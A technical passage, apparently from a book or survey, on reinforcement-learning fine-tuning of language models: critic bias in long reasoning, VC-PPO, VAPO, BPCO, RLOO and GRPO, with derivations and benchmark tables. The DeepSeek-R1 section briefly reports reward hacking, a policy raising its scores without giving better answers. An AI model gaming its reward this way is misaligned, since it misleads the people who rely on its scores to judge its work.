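Responses in early RLHF work were short. At λ = 0.95, the last residual of a 48-token summary, the only one that contains the reward, still has a weight of about 0.09 in the first token's advantage. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. At a distance of 100 tokens the weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, and at 1,000 tokens it is effectively zero. In such long responses, the advantages of early tokens consist almost entirely of differences between the critic's predictions.

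That does harm when the predictions are wrong, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why they are. CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The ByteDance team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with rewards of +1 and −1. With ordinary PPO, the responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the reward did not depend on length.

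The first reason is initialization. A reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so a critic that starts as a copy of it predicts rising values as a response grows, whatever the content. If the prediction rises by 0.01 with every token, a token far from the end gets an advantage of about 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2 at λ = 0.95, even if the response ends with a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues found in their runs that advantages were biased upward, more so for earlier tokens, and they attribute the collapse in length to this bias.

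The second is bootstrapping in the critic's targets. When λ is below 1, the final reward counts for less in the targets of earlier prefixes, as it does in their advantages, and the critic's previous estimates make up the rest. An error at one prefix becomes part of the target for the prefixes before it. Schulman and colleagues tried targets with and without bootstrapping in 2015 and noticed no difference, but their tasks gave rewards throughout each episode.

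### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λs

Yuan and colleagues' Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) addresses each cause with a separate change. Before the policy starts training, the critic trains on the observed rewards of responses from a fixed policy until its loss levels off. During the main training, the critic's targets use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages keep a smaller λ, 0.95 by default. The scores below are the percentage of attempts that solved problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

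| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λs | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the team also varied the policy's λ. The policy scored 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1, so some bootstrapping in its advantages helped despite the bias it added. The team also varied how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The team suggests that overfitting may explain the drop at 150 steps.

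The theoretical argument for separate λs is weaker than these results. Yuan and colleagues argue that any critic can be used in the policy gradient without adding bias. Their derivation correctly removes the critic's prediction at s_t, since it is a baseline. But the predictions at later prefixes stay in the formula, so a wrong critic still biases the gradient when λ is below 1.

A fixed λ also treats short and long responses differently. At 0.95 the weights λ^l add up to 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, which is roughly the number of following tokens that count. That is a large part of a 50-token answer and next to nothing in a 10,000-token one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the sum proportional to the response length l by setting

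λ = 1 − 1 / (αl), with α = 0.05.

A response of 1,000 tokens then has λ = 0.98, and one of 10,000 tokens has λ = 0.998. The formula widens the window to a twentieth of the response, and early tokens still depend on the critic for everything beyond it. Almost none of the final reward reaches the first token directly, because its weight over the full length is about e^(−1/α). For α = 0.05 this is e^(−20), or two billionths, whatever the response's length.

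VAPO combined this rule with critic pretraining, separate λs and four changes unrelated to GAE. Yue and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO with one response per prompt | 55 |
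| VAPO | 60 |

DAPO, a critic-free method derived from GRPO, had scored 50 from the same base model. Removing either of the two repairs from VC-PPO lowered VAPO's score more than removing any other component, and the responses collapsed without pretraining, as they had under plain PPO. VAPO also samples a group of 16 responses to each prompt, which added 5 points, so it is not a clean test of a critic against a group of responses.

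Once a critic is reasonably accurate, bootstrapping lets the policy learn from a response before it is finished. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* stops generation after a window of 8,000 tokens, assumes that the value at the cut equals the value one token earlier, and computes GAE on the tokens generated so far. It trains the critic only on complete responses, because the critic's targets are observed rewards. The method scored 62 on AIME 2024 from the same base model and cut training time by 60% compared with PPO on full-length responses.

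### Responses that hit the length limit

Some responses reach the length limit before giving an answer, and their rewards are a poor measure of reasoning quality, so a common remedy is to leave them out of training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) shows that leaving them out of the critic's training as well changes what PPO optimizes. Suppose half the responses to a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the rest reach the limit and get 0. The true value of the prompt is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.8. An average finished response then has an advantage of 0 instead of +0.4, and nothing encourages the policy to finish. In a run on programming problems, the average reward of finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

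To fix this, Zhou and colleagues drop unfinished responses from the policy's update but keep them in the critic's. They also found that prompts with widely varying rewards dominate the critic's gradient, because once the predictions are roughly right, most of the remaining error is noise. They even this out by dividing each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. Together with smaller critic minibatches, these changes produced relative gains over plain PPO's best validation scores of 15% on programming, 2% on mathematics and 9% on a search task. They show only one run per method and task, so the 2% gain could easily be chance.

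### Best Practice Critic Optimization

A working critic can supply a baseline from a single response, whereas RLOO and GRPO need several responses to the same prompt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to train agents, whose episodes take very different amounts of time. Each episode can go into training as soon as it ends, without waiting for the rest of a group. To keep the critic stable, the method freezes the critic's attention layers and pretrains it on a much larger dataset.

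Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, asked which details of the usual recipe make single-response training unstable. They relied mainly on a sanity test, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach a reward of nearly 100% on these problems, so a failure points to the optimization rather than the model or the data. Each run had 1,500 iterations, with 1,024 responses and four updates per iteration, and the team changed one thing at a time between runs. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to check generalization.

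Standard PPO with λ = 1 collapsed after an initial rise. Training became stable when PPO's clipping rule was replaced with DPPO's, which limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again because the critic's errors now entered the advantages. The team kept λ = 0.99 for the next experiments as a stress test.

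**Bounded values.** The rewards were 0 or 1, so no true value can lie outside that range, but the critic's linear output layer often predicted values that did. Qi and colleagues passed the output z through a scaled arctangent:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · ( ½ + arctan(z) / π )

With rewards of 0 and 1, a critic output of 0 becomes a value of 0.5 and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. This mapping removed the extreme predictions, and the training reward approached 1 even at λ = 0.99.

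**Observed-reward targets.** The critic's targets were then switched to λ = 1, as in VC-PPO, while the policy's λ stayed at 0.99. Training became faster and steadier. The experiment also showed that a common diagnostic, explained variance, can be misleading. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of its targets. Under the old targets, it rose almost to 1 because the critic was good at predicting targets made largely of its own predictions, but the policy's training was still unstable.

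**Unnormalized advantages.** Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from all advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Near the end of training, when almost every response succeeds, advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. But suppose four tokens have advantages of 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Normalization turns these into about 1.7, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.9. This amplifies differences that were mostly noise into full-sized training signals, and it discourages the two tokens at 0.01 even though they did slightly better than expected. Skipping normalization made little difference to the training reward but improved accuracy on AIME 2025.

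**Privileged information.** The critic is only needed in training, so it can have inputs that the policy must not have. Qi and colleagues gave it the reference answer to each problem. The answer depends only on the problem, so it doesn't change the true values, and using it in a baseline adds no bias. It makes the values easier to predict because the critic can compare a half-finished solution with the answer instead of solving the problem. The training reward rose faster and the explained variance was higher. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster but peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting on such a small set.

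The last step, tested without privileged information, was to use VAPO's length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 instead of 0.05. With this setting, the final residual has a weight of about e^(−2.5), or 0.08, at the first token, regardless of response length. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy peaked early and then declined. Setting λ = 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The adaptive rule's results fell between those of the two fixed settings.

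### The comparison with groups of 16

Qi and colleagues then compared the whole recipe, BPCO, with two baselines. One was a critic with observed-reward targets and length-adaptive λ, but with unbounded values and normalized advantages. The other was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All three trained the policy with DPPO and used the same number of responses per iteration. BPCO drew one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO drew 16, so BPCO covered 16 times as many prompts per iteration as Dr. GRPO.

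- On about 40,300 mathematical problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, BPCO beat both baselines in training reward and on AIME 2025. Bounding the values clearly helped here too, while leaving advantages unnormalized brought only a modest gain. Giving the critic the reference answer improved AIME accuracy, this time without the early peak. Official solutions helped a little, although they existed for only about 7,300 of the problems.
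- On two 30-billion-parameter models, BPCO beat the group baseline on Qwen3-30B-A3B and roughly equaled it on the base version of that model. On the former, the critic baseline made no progress on AIME after the first 100 steps.
- On open-ended prompts, a frozen language model graded each response of a 4-billion-parameter model against a rubric written for that prompt. BPCO learned faster than the group baseline, which eventually caught up. Showing the rubric to the critic raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

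These results refute the idea that critics are inherently too unstable for language models. They are weaker evidence that a critic is better than a group baseline. The comparison holds the number of responses fixed, which leaves out the memory and computation the critic uses, as the paper acknowledges. It also means that BPCO's advantage may come partly from seeing more prompts, although VAPO's ablation suggests the opposite, because 16 responses each to fewer prompts did better than one response each to many.

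The paper's other stated limits also matter for RLHF. Its evidence covers only mathematical and rubric rewards. Privileged critics need information from the evaluator, such as an answer or a rubric, which a reward model trained on comparisons does not provide. BPCO also assumes a known reward range, but such a reward model's scores usually have no upper or lower limit, so one would have to clip or rescale them before bounding the critic.

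### Do the predictions track individual tokens?

A critic can have high explained variance and still assign credit poorly within a response. A critic that distinguished easy problems from hard ones, but predicted the same value at every token of a response, would explain much of the variance in rewards and give every token in that response the same advantage at λ = 1.

The true value of a prefix can be measured by having the policy complete it many times and averaging the rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) did this for models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematical problems, and found that PPO's critic was hardly better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps. It then replaced the critic with these averages, computing one advantage per reasoning step to save time. This method outperformed PPO, RLOO and GRPO, and reached their best accuracy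 in as little as a third of the time despite the extra sampling. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) similarly concludes that the weakness lies in the usual critics rather than in the use of a critic, and reports that a generative critic ranks candidate actions more reliably.

Observed-reward targets do not cure this fault and may contribute to it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that sampled values often jump within a response while the critic's predictions stay nearly flat. When every prefix has the same target R, the critic's loss on one response splits into two parts:

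average of (V_t − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + average of (V_t − V̄)²

where V̄ is the mean prediction over the response. The second part penalizes any variation between tokens. In the four-token example, the loss of 0.83 consists of 0.77 for the wrong average and 0.07 for the variation (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). With unlimited data this would not matter, because the same prefix would recur with different outcomes and the true value would still minimize the total. But long prefixes almost never recur, so the critic has to generalize from single outcomes, and a flat prediction is an easy way to do so.

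Li and colleagues responded by training the critic on only three positions per response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6 with ordinary PPO to 45.6, compared with 39.3 for GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was smaller, from 48.5 to 50.5. Choosing the three positions at random gave 36.6 on the smaller model, so training on fewer positions does not help by itself.

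*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the critic gets even the direction of a change in value right, comparing its predictions with sampled values at nine points along each response. An ordinary critic had the right sign 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's alternative critic outputs a change for each token and adds these changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By Bayes' rule, a token four times as likely in failing responses as in successful ones lowers the odds of success from 1 to ¼, and the value from 0.5 to 0.2.

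With this critic, the average mathematics score rose from 34.6 to 41.6 on a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 on an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 35.4 and 38.5 on the same models. Better tracking of tokens can explain only part of the gain. When both kinds of critic trained on the same fixed policy, the new one had the right direction 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The share of advantages with the right sign rose much more, by 15 to 20 percentage points. But with rewards of 0 and 1 and λ = 1, R − V has the right sign whenever V lies between 0 and 1, as the new critic's output always does. Much of that rise therefore probably comes from bounding the values, as in BPCO. An ordinary critic with bounded outputs and the same loss beat plain PPO but scored below the cumulative version.

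## How does RLOO use other responses as the baseline?

The simplest baseline that needs no critic is a moving average of past rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues pair it with plain REINFORCE in the form

b = (1/S) Σ_s R(x_s, y_s)

where S is the number of training steps so far and each step contributes one prompt and one response. Past rewards are independent of the response that the policy draws next, so this baseline adds no bias, and updating it costs almost nothing.

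A moving-average baseline is weak because it doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each prompt. Suppose the rewards average 5 on an easy prompt and 1 on a hard one, with a variance of 1 on both, and the moving average is 3. Nearly every response to the easy prompt then gets a positive advantage, and nearly every response to the hard one gets a negative advantage, regardless of how good it is for that prompt. The mean squared advantage is the reward variance plus the squared error of the baseline, or 1 + 2² = 5 for both prompts. It would be 1 if the baseline were each prompt's own average reward.

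In RLHF, a difference in reward between two prompts may not mean anything. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would fit their choices equally well. The moving average also lags behind the policy. If the average reward has climbed steadily from 0 to 2, the average over all of training is only 1.

### The leave-one-out estimator

RLOO estimates the average reward on the current prompt from fresh samples. The policy draws G responses to the same prompt independently, and the baseline for response i is the mean reward of the others:

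b_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The gradient estimate averages over the whole group:

g = (1/G) Σ_i (R_i − b_i) ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

The table below shows the weights for the four responses with shaped rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The third column shows the weights they would have had with a moving average of 3.0 as the baseline.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus 3.0 | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group mean |
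|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.17 | −0.67 | −0.5 |

The moving average would lower the probability of all four responses, including the best. The leave-one-out baseline raises the probability of the best, lowers that of the two worst and leaves the second-best unchanged. Its advantages always add up to zero within a group. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change these advantages, so the reward model's arbitrary offsets do not affect them.

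*Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) applied this idea to the travelling salesman problem before it was used on chatbots. In this problem, a network writes out a tour as a sequence of cities, and the goal is to find the shortest tour. Earlier work usually sampled one tour per map. Kool and colleagues sampled several, compared them with one another, and reached the same performance with less data. The baseline is "free" because each extra sample also contributes its own gradient term.

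A year later, the same team's *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) gave the formula above and credited the idea of using the other samples as a baseline to VIMCO, a 2016 method by Mnih and Rezende. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Salimans and Knowles in 2014. One of the 2020 experiments used an image model with a discrete internal code. The logarithm of the gradient's variance was 13.8 for REINFORCE with no baseline, 8.5 with a baseline from additional samples and 7.1 with the leave-one-out mean. Kool and colleagues wrote that they knew of no recent work on such estimators that had included this one in its comparisons.

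Ahmadian and colleagues introduced RLOO to RLHF in 2024, using groups of two and four responses, and reported that it beat PPO. They describe the leave-one-out mean as something like a value function without parameters, which the algorithm re-estimates at every step.

### Why it is unbiased

The baseline b_i is random, since it depends on what else the policy happened to write. It does no harm because the draws are independent. Fix the other G − 1 responses, so that b_i becomes an ordinary number, and average over response i alone:

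E[ (R_i − b_i) ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) ] = E[ R_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) ] − b_i E[ ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) ] = ∇J(θ) − b_i · 0

The expected value of one term is ∇J(θ) for any fixed set of other responses, so it is still ∇J(θ) after averaging over those responses. This holds for each of the G terms, so the expected value of their mean is also ∇J(θ). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) applies the same argument to a more general estimator, which multiplies the advantage by an additional weight computed from the other responses.

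RLOO requires the G responses to be sampled independently. A program that discards duplicates and redraws until all G responses are different breaks this condition, because each draw depends on the earlier ones. Kool and colleagues derived a correction for this case in 2020. It gave them better results on the travelling salesman problem, but they point out that the two ways of sampling are nearly the same when duplicates are rare, as they are among long responses.

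### Putting a response into its own baseline

One could also subtract the mean of the whole group, μ̂, which includes the response's own reward. This violates the independence condition, but the damage turns out to be very mild. The rewards add up to R_i + (G − 1) b_i, so

μ̂ = ( R_i + (G − 1) b_i ) / G

Subtracting this from R_i and rearranging gives

R_i − b_i = G/(G − 1) · (R_i − μ̂)

Each entry in the table's fifth column is 4/3 of the entry in the last column. The factor is the same for every response in the group, so the expected gradient with the full mean as the baseline is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient and has the same direction. That fraction is 0.75 for G = 4 and 0.94 for G = 16.

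Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this identity and observe that the learning rate absorbs the constant. Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient anyway. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical advice on this kind of training, tells readers to expect the leave-one-out baseline to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". If all groups have the same size, even that is generous, as far as the baseline itself is concerned. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that the constant then cancels completely.)

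The constant matters in two situations. If group sizes vary, using the full mean as the baseline scales the gradient by 0.5 for a prompt with two responses and by 0.94 for one with sixteen, so smaller groups count for less than they should. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward, shrinking the reward's gradient to three quarters of its size changes the direction of the update in the same way as raising β by a third.

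### How large should the group be?

The leave-one-out mean is a noisy estimate of the prompt's average reward. Let σ² be the variance of the reward on a given prompt. The reward R_i contributes σ² to the variance of the advantage, and the mean of G − 1 independent rewards contributes σ²/(G − 1). Since the two are independent, the variances add:

Var(R_i − b_i) = σ² + σ²/(G − 1) = σ² · G/(G − 1)

This comes to 2σ² for G = 2, 1.33σ² for G = 4, 1.14σ² for G = 8 and 1.07σ² for G = 16. A perfect baseline, the true average, would give σ². Going from two responses to four therefore removes two thirds of the avoidable variance, and adding more responses reduces it only a little further.

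Larger groups also reduce noise because the gradient averages over more responses, but more prompts would do the same. With a budget of 64 responses per update, one can sample 4 responses to each of 16 prompts or 16 responses to each of 4 prompts. The second option reduces the variance of the advantage by only 20%, and the update then depends on which 4 prompts are sampled.

The smallest possible group is a pair. Each response is then the other's baseline, and the estimate reduces to

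g = ½ (R_1 − R_2) ( ∇ log π_θ(y_1 | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_2 | x) )

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, which is also all that human comparisons determine about a reward model's scores.

The earlier prompt with two equally likely responses, worth 11 and 10, shows that RLOO's estimate is correct on average. The true derivative with respect to the first logit was 0.25. Half the time, the policy draws the same response twice, and the estimate is 0. The other half, it draws one of each, and the estimate is ½ × 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The average is therefore 0.25. With the full group mean as the baseline, the estimates would be 0 and 0.25, which average to half the true value. The exact baseline of 10.5 gave 0.25 on every draw, whereas RLOO's estimates vary between 0 and 0.5 because it estimates the baseline from a single other response.

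### Borrowing from other prompts

When groups are this small, the average over other prompts regains some appeal. It is the wrong average, but a steady one. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, mix the two:

b_i = (1 − λ) · (mean of the prompt's other responses) + λ · (mean over the other prompts in the batch)

This λ is unrelated to the λ in GAE. For a large batch, the best λ is v/(s + v). Here v is the error variance of the leave-one-out mean, which is σ²/(G − 1) averaged over prompts, and s is the variance of the true average rewards between prompts. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.2 and half 0.8, with rewards of 0 and 1. Then σ² is 0.16 and s is 0.09, so the best λ is 0.64 for pairs, 0.37 for groups of four and 0.20 for groups of eight. The gradient remains unbiased because neither average includes the response's own reward and λ is calculated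 from the other prompts.

The team compared the baselines by training a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each run had 500 steps of 64 problems, and the final accuracies below are averages over five random seeds.

| Baseline | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the other prompts | 54.2% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
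| Leave-one-out mean | 54.5% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| Mixture | 55.2% | 57.3% | 58.9% |

Most of the improvement from left to right comes from training on more responses rather than from the baseline. Even the mean over other prompts gained 3 points when the policy trained on four times as many responses. The leave-one-out mean was clearly better than it only with eight responses per prompt. The mixture was best throughout, by less than a point on this small model and by 1.1 to 4.3 points over the leave-one-out mean on mathematics with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. All of these rewards came from automatic checks and had the same scale for every problem. A reward model's arbitrary offsets between prompts would increase s and move the best λ toward zero, which is plain RLOO.

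### The baseline with the least variance

Even the true average reward is not the best possible baseline. Write s(y) for ∇ log π_θ(y | x) and ‖s(y)‖² for its squared length, the sum of the squares of all its components. The average gradient doesn't depend on b, so minimizing the variance means minimizing E[ (R − b)² ‖s(y)‖² ]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[ ‖s(y)‖² R ] / E[ ‖s(y)‖² ]

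which is an average of the rewards in which responses with large gradients count for more. These are often the improbable ones. In the two-response example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the squared gradients are in the ratio 0.01 to 0.81, so

b* = (0.9 × 0.01 × 11 + 0.1 × 0.81 × 10) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81) = 10.1

This is the baseline that removed all the scatter there, whereas the expected reward was 10.9.

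Practical algorithms use the mean reward because the optimal baseline, b*, takes much more computation. Backpropagation normally returns one gradient summed over the batch, but b* depends on the length of each response's gradient, taken over billions of parameters. The program must compute these lengths before it can weight the responses. The mean minimizes the average squared error (R − b)², which ignores the gradients. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives b* for language models and presents the mean as the common but suboptimal choice. The mean equals b* whenever the reward is uncorrelated with the squared gradient length.

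*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) approximates b* with little compute by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared length of a response's gradient then grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the response, so b* becomes an average of the rewards weighted by token count. If the first three responses in the running example had 100 tokens each and the fourth had 300, the baseline would fall from 1.0 to 0.83.

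The formula includes each response's own reward, which is no longer harmless here. By the same algebra as before, including it multiplies the leave-one-out advantage by 1 minus the response's share of the group's tokens. This factor is 0.83 for the short responses and 0.5 for the long one. Because it depends on length, it introduces a bias that changing the learning rate can't correct. Leaving out the response's own reward would avoid this bias.

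The measured benefit of Hao and colleagues' baseline was small. With eight responses per prompt, their method scored 68.5% on AIME 2024, against 68.0% for GRPO, and 50.0% on AIME 2025, against 50.2%. GRPO also differs by dividing by the standard deviation, so even these small gaps don't isolate the effect of the baseline. Williams's early simulations also suggested little benefit, and there is so far little reason to replace the mean as the baseline.

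### The algorithm

RLOO needs the policy, the reference model and the reward model, one network fewer than PPO. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample G responses to each from the current policy, independently and without filtering out unlikely tokens.
2. Run the reward model on each complete response to get r(x, y_i).
3. Add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under the policy and under the reference model, and compute the shaped reward R_i = r(x, y_i) − β( log π_θ(y_i | x) − log π_ref(y_i | x) ).
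4. For each response, compute the mean shaped reward of the other G − 1 responses to the same prompt, and subtract it to get the advantage A_i. Hold A_i constant from here on.
5. Compute the loss, which is minus the average over all responses of A_i Σ_t log π_θ(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}), and take one gradient step to reduce it.
6. Discard the responses and return to step 1.

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss for reasoning problems, without the KL term, and uses 2 prompts with 32 responses each per update. A correct answer earns 100, a wrong answer in the required format 10, and anything else 0. The advantage of a wrong but well-formatted answer therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. If 8 of the 32 responses are correct and the other 24 are wrong but well formatted, each wrong one has an advantage of 10 − 1,030/31, or about −23,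 and the policy moves away from it. If no response is correct and half are well formatted, the same reward of 10 has an advantage of 10 − 150/31, or about +5, so the policy learns the format even though it cannot solve the problem.

### Where the method runs out

The baseline requires several generations for every prompt, which takes a lot of compute. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that sampling takes longer than it would with a moving-average baseline. RLOO also cannot use a prompt that has only one response, as when a user's conversation has taken place only once.

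A second limit is that when all responses in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of p, this happens to a group of G responses with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.5, it affects half of all pairs but only one in eight groups of four. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight consist entirely of failures. From the recorded solve rates of about 216,000 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. The gradient estimate remains unbiased because the mixed groups compensate for those with equal rewards, but the computation used on the latter produces no update. A critic that predicted a success rate of 0.3 would still give each response in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.3.

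This problem is rare with reward models because they return real numbers, so exact ties almost never occur. Even when two responses have equal scores, their shaped rewards differ if their KL terms differ. However, four responses of nearly the same quality can get scores a few hundredths apart, and RLOO then makes a correspondingly small update in a direction that is mostly noise.

The third limit is that RLOO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the running example, every token of the best response gets 1.33, including the tokens of any mistake it contains. The leave-one-out mean estimates V(s_1), the value of the prompt alone, and RLOO uses it at every position where PPO would use V(s_t). For the four-token response with a final reward of 2, the critic's predictions led to advantages of 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5 at λ = 1. If the other responses to that prompt had averaged 1.0,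 RLOO would have given all four tokens an advantage of 1.0. Over many samples, a harmful token still appears more often in bad responses than in good ones, so its probability eventually falls, but each response provides much less precise information about it. Ahmadian and colleagues leave open how a leave-one-out baseline would work for partial responses with intermediate rewards.

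## What does GRPO do differently?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed GRPO while training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a variant of PPO that avoids the computation and difficulty of training a critic. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but, like RLOO, calculates its baseline from several responses to the same prompt. It also divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and averages the objective over the response's length. Most of the later debate about GRPO concerns these two steps.

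### The objective, term by term

For each prompt, the old policy generates G responses y_1 to y_G, and the reward model gives them the scores r_1 to r_G. GRPO maximizes

J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_{i,t} } ]

with A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i and ρ_{i,t} is the probability ratio of its t-th token.

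Subtracting the group mean from each score gives RLOO's advantage times (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in every group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the scale of the scores. All tokens of a response share the advantage A_i. The minimum and the clip come from PPO. D_{i,t} estimates the divergence from the reference model at that token. This penalty is a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward, so the advantages depend only on the scores. The factor 1/|y_i| averages over the tokens of a response, so a long response has the same total weight as a short one.

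Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step. It normalizes all the step rewards in a group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward. If a response has three steps with normalized rewards of 0.5, −1 and 0.8, the tokens in those steps get advantages of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. This gives tokens in different steps different credit without a critic, but it needs a reward model that can score individual steps.

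The original GRPO run started from a model already trained on worked solutions and used about 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K and the competition-level MATH. It sampled 64 responses per question, with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.04, a batch size of 1,024 and a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the training questions. Training updated the policy only once per batch, so every probability ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. In practice, the first published GRPO results therefore came from REINFORCE with a normalized group baseline, a KL term and averaging over response length.

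### How DeepSeek-R1 used it

GRPO became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two reasoning models. One of them, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model with no supervised stage, and its rewards came only from rules that checked the answer and its format. Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, with β = 0.001. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning because it had observed reward hacking, in which the policy learns to get higher scores without giving better answers.

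R1 used both kinds of reward. Its first reinforcement-learning stage combined the checks with a reward for keeping to one language. The second stage added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety on general prompts, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because more training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The best-known use of GRPO is therefore mostly evidence about how it works with checked rewards, and its preference rewards came largely from a model's judgments instead of people's.

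### What the standard deviation does to reward-model scores

Suppose the four rewards in the running example are raw scores. Their mean is 1.0 and their variance is (1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.375, so the standard deviation is 0.61.

| Response | Score | Score minus group mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
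| Third | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

(Some programs divide the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G, which gives 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71.) Within this group, GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by 1.22. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because this factor differs from group to group.

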